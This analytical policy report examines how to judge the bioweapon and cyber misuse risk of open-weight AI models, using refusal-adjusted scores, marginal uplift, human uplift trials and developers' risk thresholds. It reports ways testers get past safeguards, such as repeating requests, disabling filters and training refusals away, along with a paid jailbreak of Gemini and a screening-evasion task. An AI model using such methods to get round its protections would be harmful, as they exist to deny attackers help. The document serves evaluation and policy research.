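A model's relative position, its distance from the current frontier, does not show whether it is dangerous. Its absolute position is what it can do, regardless of other models. If every model improves by ten points, their relative positions stay the same, but all become more capable of causing harm. A model that is always six months behind the leader will reach any fixed level of danger six months after the leader does.

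Claude Opus 4 is a useful fixed reference point because it was the first model for which Anthropic turned on its stricter protections, in May 2025. It scores 143.4 on the ECI. Kimi K2.6 scores eight points higher, and GPT-5.5 Pro is roughly eight points above Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 also scores slightly higher than GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released shortly after it began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. Kimi K2.6 therefore trails the frontier but exceeds the general capability level at which a leading developer first decided that strong safeguards were necessary. Its refusal rate on BioTIER was nevertheless low.

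Epoch's scores are uncertain, and its intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Claude Opus 4 (140.4 to 150.4) overlap slightly. Public benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of open models. As a rough check, doubling Kimi K2.6's distance from GPT-5.5 Pro to allow for this would lower its score to about 144, still level with Claude Opus 4. CAISI's separate tests also suggest that GLM-5.2 is ahead of Claude Opus 4, since they place it level with GPT-5.2, which scores ten points above Claude Opus 4 on Epoch's index.

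A more serious weakness is that the ECI measures general ability, whereas Anthropic acted mainly because of Claude Opus 4's abilities in biology. A model could score higher than Claude Opus 4 on the ECI because it is better at mathematics and coding, even if it is worse at virology. The accounts from SaferAI and RAND make that less likely for the leading open-weight models, but neither mentions Kimi K2.6. A better test would compare Kimi K2.6's VCT score with Claude Opus 4's, with refusals removed from both.

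Passing Claude Opus 4's level also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's designation was precautionary, and Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). If she is right, Anthropic may have acted before it needed to. But a developer whose model has passed that level can no longer justify light safeguards just by pointing to stronger models. It needs evidence that its own model is safe, or that Anthropic set the bar too low.

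### Refusals that lower the score

A model that refuses a test question usually gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty,

measured score = (1 − share refused) × success rate when the model tries

If a model refuses 30% of the tasks in a test and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 42%. A tester who treats the refusals as inability would take it for a much weaker model.

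Refusals can make the measured lag too short or too long. If the leading closed models refuse more than open ones, their scores understate the frontier and the lag looks shorter than it is. If the model under test refuses often, it looks weaker than it is, and its developer can cite the low score as a reason for light safeguards. That reasoning would be circular, because an attacker who removes the refusals regains the full capability.

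CAISI partly corrected for this by testing versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with the outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. It left in place the refusals trained into each model, including GLM-5.2, so its results may still underestimate what the models can do. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the UK AI Security Institute's short cyber tasks, but the institute got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

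The effect of refusals depends on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's cyber requests when they stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten attack-building tasks that didn't state one. A test made up of openly malicious requests would therefore have badly underestimated its hacking ability.

The most reliable correction is to train the refusals away before testing, as Thinking Machines did with its Inkling models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact, so a little further training can bring them back. A test without refusals therefore shows what a capable user could get from an open-weight model.

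Few developers seem to go this far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights and reviewed 37 model families released since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The developers of the other models have therefore rarely published the evidence that a claim of low risk requires, though this doesn't show that their models are dangerous.

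### Capability removed on purpose

A low score can also reflect a real weakness that the developer introduced on purpose. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to be better at cyber work, then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

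Developers can reduce a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* presents this filtering as a way to build safeguards that resist tampering, because a model that never learned something has no hidden ability for an attacker to restore. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk. An attacker might still supply the missing knowledge through further training. To learn how durable the reduction is, testers would have to train the model on offensive cyber material and measure how quickly the ability returns.

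Deliberately reducing a model's capability complicates any comparison of capability with safeguards, because the resulting low score reflects a safeguard. An analyst who recorded only Hy4's cyber score and its refusals might miss this, classify it as a weak model with light protection, and count it as support for the proportionality argument. To estimate the danger from the model, the analyst should use the reduced score, provided the reduction survives retraining. To explain why developers' safeguards differ, the analyst should count the reduction as a safeguard and estimate what the model could have done without it.

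A model that scores well in general but unusually badly in a domain such as cyber may have had its ability there deliberately reduced, or its developer may have neglected the subject. The developer's account of the training, checked by outsiders, would help distinguish the two. GLM-5.2 shows no sign of such a reduction, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than overall.

Ding and Anderson connect the Chinese companies' changes to a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, pointed to capability, saying that models are approaching the point where they could do real harm. The companies may have had both motives, so even a model's low capability can partly result from the pressures that the incentive explanation describes.

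## Estimating what a less capable model adds to the risk

A capability test shows how much a model could help an attacker. The risk the model adds also depends on what the attacker could use instead, which a test of one model can't measure. Defenders of the proportionality argument need to know the added risk. So does any developer about to publish a model's weights, because it can't take them back if its estimate is wrong.

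### From the open-model debate to release decisions

The idea of marginal risk comes from a debate about open-weight models. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging an open model's risk by comparing the model with its substitutes. A model's explanation of how to culture a virus, for instance, adds little danger if a textbook explains it equally well. They did not claim that open models are harmless. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that they traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same two features: users can customise them, and developers can hardly monitor them.

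Developers now make this comparison when they decide what to release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* calls for staff to identify comparable models as a reference class for each frontier model, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has a section on marginal risk. Because the best open model keeps improving, the same new model looks less dangerous the later its developer releases it. Comparing the model with a textbook avoids this problem, since a textbook is about as useful to an attacker one year as the next.

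Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that marginal-risk results can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. If one developer compares its model with a search engine and another compares its model with the best open model, both may report negligible marginal risk, but their findings are very different.

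### Calculating marginal uplift

Marginal uplift depends on which alternatives the attacker can actually use:

marginal uplift = help from this model − help from the best usable alternative

If the result is negative, the marginal uplift is zero, because the attacker would simply use the alternative.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, a well-protected frontier model would give an attacker 100 points of help if it complied. A less capable, unprotected model gives 90, and the next-best unprotected model gives 80. The 90-point model adds 10 points, because the attacker can't get the frontier model's help and the best usable alternative gives 80. A developer that compared the 90-point model with the frontier model would wrongly conclude that it adds nothing.

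A less capable model without safeguards therefore adds more to the risk when the leading developers protect their models better. If the frontier model's safeguards failed, the less capable model's marginal uplift would drop from 10 to zero. The added risk can also differ between domains. In FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, an attacker could break the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars in every domain except biology. An analyst should therefore count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a usable alternative for someone planning a chemical attack, but probably not for someone planning a biological one.

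Attackers also differ in what they can use. A criminal group might pay for a skilled jailbreak or steal a model's weights, while a lone novice is limited to what is easy to find. Zhang argues that pre-release assessments often don't specify the attacker, and proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money and technical sophistication largely determine whether a protected model is a usable alternative.

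Commey models these differences mathematically. If a developer withholds a model, each kind of actor may still find an adequate substitute, for instance through theft or a rival's release. Suppose that actors of one kind find substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that one of them still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Releasing a model that gives help *q* therefore adds, on average,

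q × e^(−λt)

to what that actor would otherwise have had at that date.

Commey initially assumes a rate λ of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, such as the many independent people who maintain software. After one year, release would add about 39% of the model's help for these attackers and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get a substitute, would gain nearly all of it. Because the rates are assumed, the percentages only illustrate the reasoning. Commey also stresses that release isn't necessarily better even if defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers, since opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh that advantage.

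Commey's model also gives a reason to put safeguards on open weights even though experts can remove them. The release adds most to what opportunistic attackers can do, and Commey assumes that safeguards can still deter these attackers, while a sophisticated attacker removes the safeguards and gets the AI model's full help.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI faced this question in August 2025 as it prepared to release its gpt-oss models with open weights. It ran a worst-case study of what someone could do with the models after tampering with them. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that people rarely write down. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's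 estimate for human experts.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* reports that OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, which included OpenAI's own GPT-5, released two days later. This is weak support for the release because a gap of 1.2 points is small, and an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards gains nothing from its higher score.

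The comparison with DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 is more relevant, because anyone could already download them, but its result was less reassuring. Zhang reports the study's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss could add new capabilities for biological misuse. A model can therefore be less capable than the best closed models and still add to the risk, as the invented model that scores 90 does. OpenAI released gpt-oss anyway, so it presumably considered the added risk small enough to accept. Calculating marginal uplift can't determine how much added risk is acceptable.

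### Reflection's case for Beam

Reflection AI has published one of the most detailed marginal-risk cases, for its first open model, Beam. It released the weights on 16 October 2026, and its safety report is dated 5 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). Outsiders could therefore examine the case only after the release had become irreversible.

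Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. A model gets this rating if it neither materially shifts the balance between attack and defence nor materially expands the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the rating did not mean Beam posed no danger.

For biology, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GPT-oss 120B. It ran every test three times on each model, at the model's highest reasoning setting. Four of the tests measure knowledge. In the other two, the model works as an agent with software tools, either dividing a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make or trying to disguise a sequence from suppliers' checks.

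| Test | Beam | Best of the other 12 | Beam's rank among 13 | Reference score for human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 8th | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 8th | 14% |
| VCT, text questions only | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Work with human pathogens | 61% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 1st | 31% |
| DNA fragment design | 82.1% | 100% (three models) | 11th | None |
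| Evading DNA screening | 27.9% | 46.2% (Kimi K3) | 11th | None |

If these scores are a fair measure of help, Beam's marginal uplift is zero on five of the six tests. Its lead on the sixth is about one answer in 300. This is good evidence that Beam doesn't extend what downloadable models can do in biology, and it supports Reflection's conclusion that Beam's contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

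The table also shows that this baseline is now high. All 13 models beat the expert reference score on the questions about human pathogens, and the lowest scored 48.3%. Beam can add almost nothing to the help these models already provide and still be a very knowledgeable assistant for someone working with dangerous viruses.

Average scores can understate what an attacker would get, because an attacker who could recognise a good answer would keep trying until one appeared. On the screening task, Beam ranked 11th on average but 5th, with a score of 51.6%, when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts. Reflection cautions that both agent tasks used only ten DNA sequences and that nobody ordered or assembled any DNA.

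There is less evidence on chemistry. Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry part of WMDP, where the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection tested cyber capabilities with 50 hacking exercises from the security company Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones, about half of the medium ones and the second-highest number of hard ones. It beat every Western open model but not the leading open models overall, so its marginal uplift would be positive if the baseline included only Western models. Reflection was right to use the wider baseline, because few attackers would care where a model came from.

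The scores don't measure how cheaply an attacker could run the model. Reflection says Beam needs three to four times less computation than many models of its class. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Matt Marshall, 2026) describes efficiency as the company's main selling point. If the saving carries over to harmful tasks, an attacker could make several times as many attempts for the same money. Thinking Machines considered how easy its Inkling models are to use by looking at how accessible and customisable they are and at their ability to handle more than text.

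The baseline also changed the day before Beam came out, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. That model wasn't among Reflection's 12. A stronger alternative could only lower Beam's marginal uplift, so leaving it out doesn't weaken Reflection's conclusion.

### The Beam uplift trial

Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 participants who had no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the assigned model. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, and the final score also reflected how many stages the plan covered in the right order.

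The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and treats it as only one piece of evidence.

A trial this small could easily have missed a large difference. Reflection doesn't report the trial's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose Beam would enable half of such novices to score above zero and Kimi K3 only a fifth. With ten people in each group, a standard test (Fisher's exact test, at the usual 5% level) would detect that difference only about 13% of the time. Two Kimi K3 users scored above zero, so at least eight of the ten Beam users would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically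 significant.

Reflection nevertheless concludes from the trial that neither model offers novices material uplift. The many zeros suggest that most people like these participants would make no progress in five hours with either model. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift over using the internet alone. The participant who scored 56 is also hard to dismiss, because one success in ten may matter more than the typical result in a study of catastrophic misuse, and ten people are too few to show whether it was luck.

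Refusals may also have lowered the Beam group's scores, and an attacker with the weights can remove that safeguard. Reflection doesn't mention removing it for the trial, and in the company's separate safety tests Beam refused 83.3% of harmful biological requests, compared with 63.0% for Kimi K3.

### Evidence from larger human trials

Two larger studies compared people using frontier models with people using only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial explains why they ran it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

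The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. The AI group used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers turned off. In that group, 5.2% (about four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

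These numbers make a very large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a substantial one. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. An improvement of six points would nearly double the internet group's success rate. Marshall and colleagues also note that the many failures in both groups limited the trial's statistical power.

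Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the results similarly in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It is somewhat confident that there was no large effect, but sees signs that AI helped modestly with individual tasks. People with AI needed fewer attempts on some tasks and finished some earlier.

The trial's weak result may not hold for models released since then. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security News Wire. Better models could remove that obstacle. If novices had failed only because they lacked manual skill, a much better model might not help them much more.

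In the second study, the UK AI Security Institute's protocol-writing test, access to frontier models multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect on the success rate depends on what the rate was without the models. To use invented figures, a 10% success rate with only the internet would rise to about 34% with model access, and a 1% rate would rise to about 4.5%.

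The two results are compatible, because a person can write a feasible plan with a model's help and still fail to carry it out. The institute's result suggests that frontier models remove some of the difficulty of planning, while the laboratory trial suggests that much difficulty remains. A developer that cites only the laboratory trial is choosing the more reassuring measure. The institute's figure of 4.7 describes only one step of a longer process, so critics who cite it alone leave out the rest.

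Neither study included a weaker model, but the laboratory trial is still useful for judging one, because the mid-2025 frontier models it used are well behind the frontier of late 2026. If a new model is no better at biology than those models, the trial is fairly direct evidence that it wouldn't give novices a large advantage in the laboratory. That supports the proportionality argument for models at or below that level. The evidence doesn't cover attackers with scientific training or the leading open-weight models, some of which have since passed the mid-2025 frontier in general capability.

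The protocol study is harder to apply to weaker models. A weaker model might give much less help, or it might write protocols good enough to give nearly the same benefit. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test with models of several capability levels.

To measure uplift and marginal uplift in the same trial, researchers would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the best unprotected model already available, and one with the new model after its refusals had been removed. The marginal uplift is the difference in success rate between the second and third groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, those two groups would need about 290 people each, which together is almost four times as many participants as the laboratory trial had.

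Developers will therefore usually have to use capability tests to estimate small differences. They can use small trials to look for very large effects, but a small trial that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that a model adds nothing. Treating it as strong evidence would reward developers for running the smallest trials.

### When several releases add up

Even a perfect measurement of one model's marginal uplift can be misleading about what several models add together. If three unprotected models each give 90 points of help on the invented scale and the next-best gives 80, removing any one of the three would change nothing, because the attacker would switch to one of the others. Each model's marginal uplift is therefore zero. But removing all three would cut the attacker's help from 90 to 80, so together they add 10 points.

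Each of the three developers can truthfully claim that its model makes no difference, although the three models together make a difference of 10 points. If the models came out one after another, the first added 10 points and the later ones added nothing. If they came out together, release order can't be used to assign the 10 points. One solution is to average each model's contribution over every possible order of release. Each model would come first in a third of the orders, so each would be assigned 3⅓ points. This divides responsibility, but one developer acting alone still couldn't have reduced the help available to the attacker.

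A related problem arises when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose that a developer may release a model only if it gives attackers at most 5% more help than the best unprotected model already available. Ten models come out in turn, each 3% above the last. Every one passes, but by the end attackers have

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

times the help they started with, an increase of 34%. With the baseline fixed at the starting point, the second release would already have failed, because two steps of 3% make 6.1%.

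A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it would block a developer whose model adds nothing to the risk once several competitors have released stronger models. It makes sense to report both figures, since the moving baseline shows what this release changes and the fixed one shows how far the danger has risen. Reflection's comparison with 12 current models provides the first figure. To provide the second, Reflection would also have had to compare Beam with the open models available at some earlier date.

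Developers can reply that they are responsible only for their own decisions. They can't recall other companies' weights, so withholding a model that adds nothing to the risk would hurt legitimate users without slowing attackers. This argument is strongest when an equally capable model is already available without effective safeguards.

BioTIER's results partly test whether a less capable model adds to the risk. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model tested, answered 379 of the dangerous questions (95.2%), so a new model could answer at most 19 that it didn't. If what matters is whether some model will answer, a less capable model adds almost nothing to the risk.

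The permissive models still matter a great deal as a group. Marshall and colleagues also pooled the July results of four leading closed models, one each from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Together they answered only about 60% of the dangerous questions, and Anthropic's model contributed none. A person restricted to those four would lose more than a third of the answers. But removing DeepSeek-V3.1 alone would make little difference, much as in the invented case of three equal models, because Mistral's models refuse only about a tenth of the questions.

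BioTIER can't show whether the answers are good, which limits how far it supports the reply. Suppose the older model gets half of its 379 answers right and a newer, equally permissive model gets 80% right. The newer model answers no additional questions, but it gives about 110 more correct answers. Marshall and colleagues' own warning about permissive models also depends on capability, since they say the leading model's strictness matters far less if a comparably capable permissive model is easily accessible. A developer that relies on the reply therefore has to show that the model already in circulation is both as capable and as permissive as its own.

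The reply is also weaker when the permissive alternative is a hosted model, because its developer can still tighten the safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of BioTIER's dangerous questions in May and 73.5% in July. None of the May refusals came from safeguards outside the model, but almost all of the July refusals did. A developer that had cited the May version to justify its own weak safeguards would have lost much of that justification within weeks. Developers can't tighten the safeguards on open weights in this way, so the baseline those weights set can only rise.

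*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to open-weight releases, in which decisions depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context, not precedent. Under such a rule, a rival's earlier release could count as evidence about the risk but wouldn't by itself justify another release. This would help with the problem of successive baselines, in which each release changes what the next developer can cite. Reflection could not undo the release of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, but it controlled whether anyone could download Beam, and later developers can now cite Beam in their own comparisons.

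## Comparing developers' risk thresholds

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" by comparing it with other open-weight models. OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021. The same model could therefore fall below Reflection's threshold and above OpenAI's, even if the two companies agreed about what it can do. A developer that reports a model as below its threshold has already chosen which attacker to consider, what baseline to use, how much harm counts, what evidence is enough and who makes the decision.

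### The wording of the thresholds

The thresholds look similar at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Forum's member companies share the core idea that a model needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards once it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat.

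Developers' thresholds differ in their details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two chemical and biological thresholds, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) records the baseline in a 2026 Meta document (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The Frontier Model Forum gives the May 2025 wording of Amazon's threshold and the rest of Meta's.

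| Threshold | Who the model would help | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | None in the definition | Weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
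| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI | Success at complex chemical and biological work |
| Amazon | People who aren't experts in the subject | Other public research and tools | Reliable production and use of a weapon |
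| Reflection, above "Limited" | Novices, in its trial | Comparable open-weight models | A material expansion of threats, or a material shift between attack and defence |

A developer's choice of baseline can change its verdict on a model. Suppose a novice scores 10 points with the tools of 2021, 50 with the best AI already available and 52 with a new model. OpenAI, which compares the new model with 2021 tools, would measure a gain of 42 points, while Meta, which compares it with the best available AI, would measure a gain of 2.

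Developers also label attackers' skill differently. Microsoft's 2025 framework calls someone with a general science education "medium-skilled", while Anthropic gives the same kind of person as an example of a basic technical background. Google describes its attacker's resources instead of their training. Anterola and colleagues take this to imply a similar level of expertise, but a novice with ample resources would need very different help from an expert with few.

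Thresholds also change over time. In May 2025, Google's threshold concerned a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. By September, it concerned the additional expected harm from a model's help. Anthropic's 2025 version compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. Its current threshold for known weapons is defined without this comparison.

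In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat it had in mind. The earlier version covered models that "significantly help" capable teams build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had acknowledged in April that many models already met this wording if it was read literally, and that this reading didn't match the risk it cared about. The new version covers somewhat less destructive weapons but requires more of the model, which must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The change may be an improvement, since a threshold that many models cross does little to distinguish them. But a model that met the old threshold, read literally, could fall below the new one with no change in its abilities.

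### Evidence and decisions

OpenAI uses test scores to indicate whether a model has reached its "High" threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how this worked for GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to organisations it approves. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer biological questions. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the indicative score for "High" is 80%.

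GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, just under the mark. Because safety training can hide a model's capabilities, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which was 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the "High" marks on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it in that category. A developer that used only the unadjusted score would have put the model below the mark on this test. GPT-6 Astra, a product with identical weights, refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3% before any adjustment, 15 points lower than GPT-Rosalind-6.

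A mark of 80% also doesn't define how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the "High" threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same problem with words like "significant" and "meaningful". It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but says nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

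Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would put a model over a threshold. When a model is over a threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the model won't make users, or anyone who steals it, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This allows for better evidence as the science improves, but also for disagreement, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

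Insiders make the decision at both companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and share it with the board and an oversight trust. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only in certain cases, such as when the trust requests one, and crossing a biological threshold doesn't automatically require one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal advisory group that may review the company's determinations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that may oversee them. In August, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and divided oversight of biological and other extreme risks among other units, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*.

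### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues try to put the developers' thresholds on one scale. They propose a minimum threshold for every developer and a shared way to measure it, and would let any company adopt a stricter one. For misuse, their common unit is expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack. The researchers multiply this total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights.

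The formula shows why Google's and OpenAI's thresholds can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, and each success would kill 1,000 people. The model adds 5 expected deaths a year if novices make 5 attempts a year, and 500 if they make 500. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model lets a novice do, which is the same in both cases, while Google's depends on the expected harm the model adds, which is 100 times greater in the second.

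#### Cyberattacks

The method works best for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, while Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as "High" and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic could still restrict the model for other reasons, but the model's status under the policy did not indicate its cyber risk.

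The researchers propose that any model should get stronger safeguards once its success rate on the full simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. They fix the amount of computation in advance, because models get further when they can use more. To stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This precaution doesn't work as intended, because with their method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A bad run of luck can also hide a dangerous model. One that truly succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time:

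0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

More attempts would reduce the second problem. Solving the first would require a lower limit above some positive figure, such as 5%.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the cost of releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public. They start from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage and calculate that the model would add about $68 billion. The developer's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added damage below $1 billion, a figure taken from a California law's definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and the calculation ignores how much AI would help defenders. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the proposed threshold doesn't depend on them.

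#### Biological weapons

For biology, the researchers don't arrive at a threshold that anyone could apply today. They find that the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe much the same danger, but consider this agreement "only textual". To turn it into a number, they divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage:

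P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

When an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, such as acquiring materials, the chance of completing it is the chance that at least one of them works. Current language models help most with planning and other work that depends on information. The need for practical skill and physical obstacles still limit attackers in the later stages, although the researchers warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening those barriers.

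Nobody can check such a model against experience, since sophisticated biological attacks are so rare. The available tests aren't an adequate substitute. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that AI systems can still improve on, that several organisations have validated and that covers a whole attack, and found none. VCT, the virology test, meets the first two conditions but covers only part of one stage of an attack.

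They therefore describe what a future threshold should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. The model would be over the threshold if it multiplied the chance of success by some preset factor, such as two, in the 90th-percentile scenario, and if the improvement came mainly from the hardest stages: acquisition, formulation and delivery.

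That last condition matters for less capable models. Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total. If a model raised the chance of getting through planning from 50% to 100%, and the later stages together had a 0.1% chance, the total would rise from 0.05% to 0.1%. The attacker would be twice as likely to succeed but would still almost certainly fail. The proposed rule would place this model below the threshold, whereas a rule based only on the ratio would place it at the threshold. Whether a model that helps mainly with planning needs strong safeguards therefore depends on whether the threshold is based on relative or absolute risk, and capability tests cannot settle that choice.

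The paper's third threshold covers automated AI research, which isn't a form of misuse. A model would cross it if, for at least three months, it caused AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend.

### A numerical threshold in use

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, set numerical rules for deciding whether a model gives attackers material uplift, then applied them to an unreleased model. Their 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. The first three domains involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people, and the nuclear scenario involved smuggling weapons material.

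One group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Another group never used the model, and a third used it from the start. People without the model had an ordinary search engine. Experts then graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which ones were made with the model.

The model gives material uplift if, on at least one measure, the plans made with it meet three conditions:

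1. The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures.
2. The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's full range.
3. Both of these hold for writing new plans and for revising old ones.

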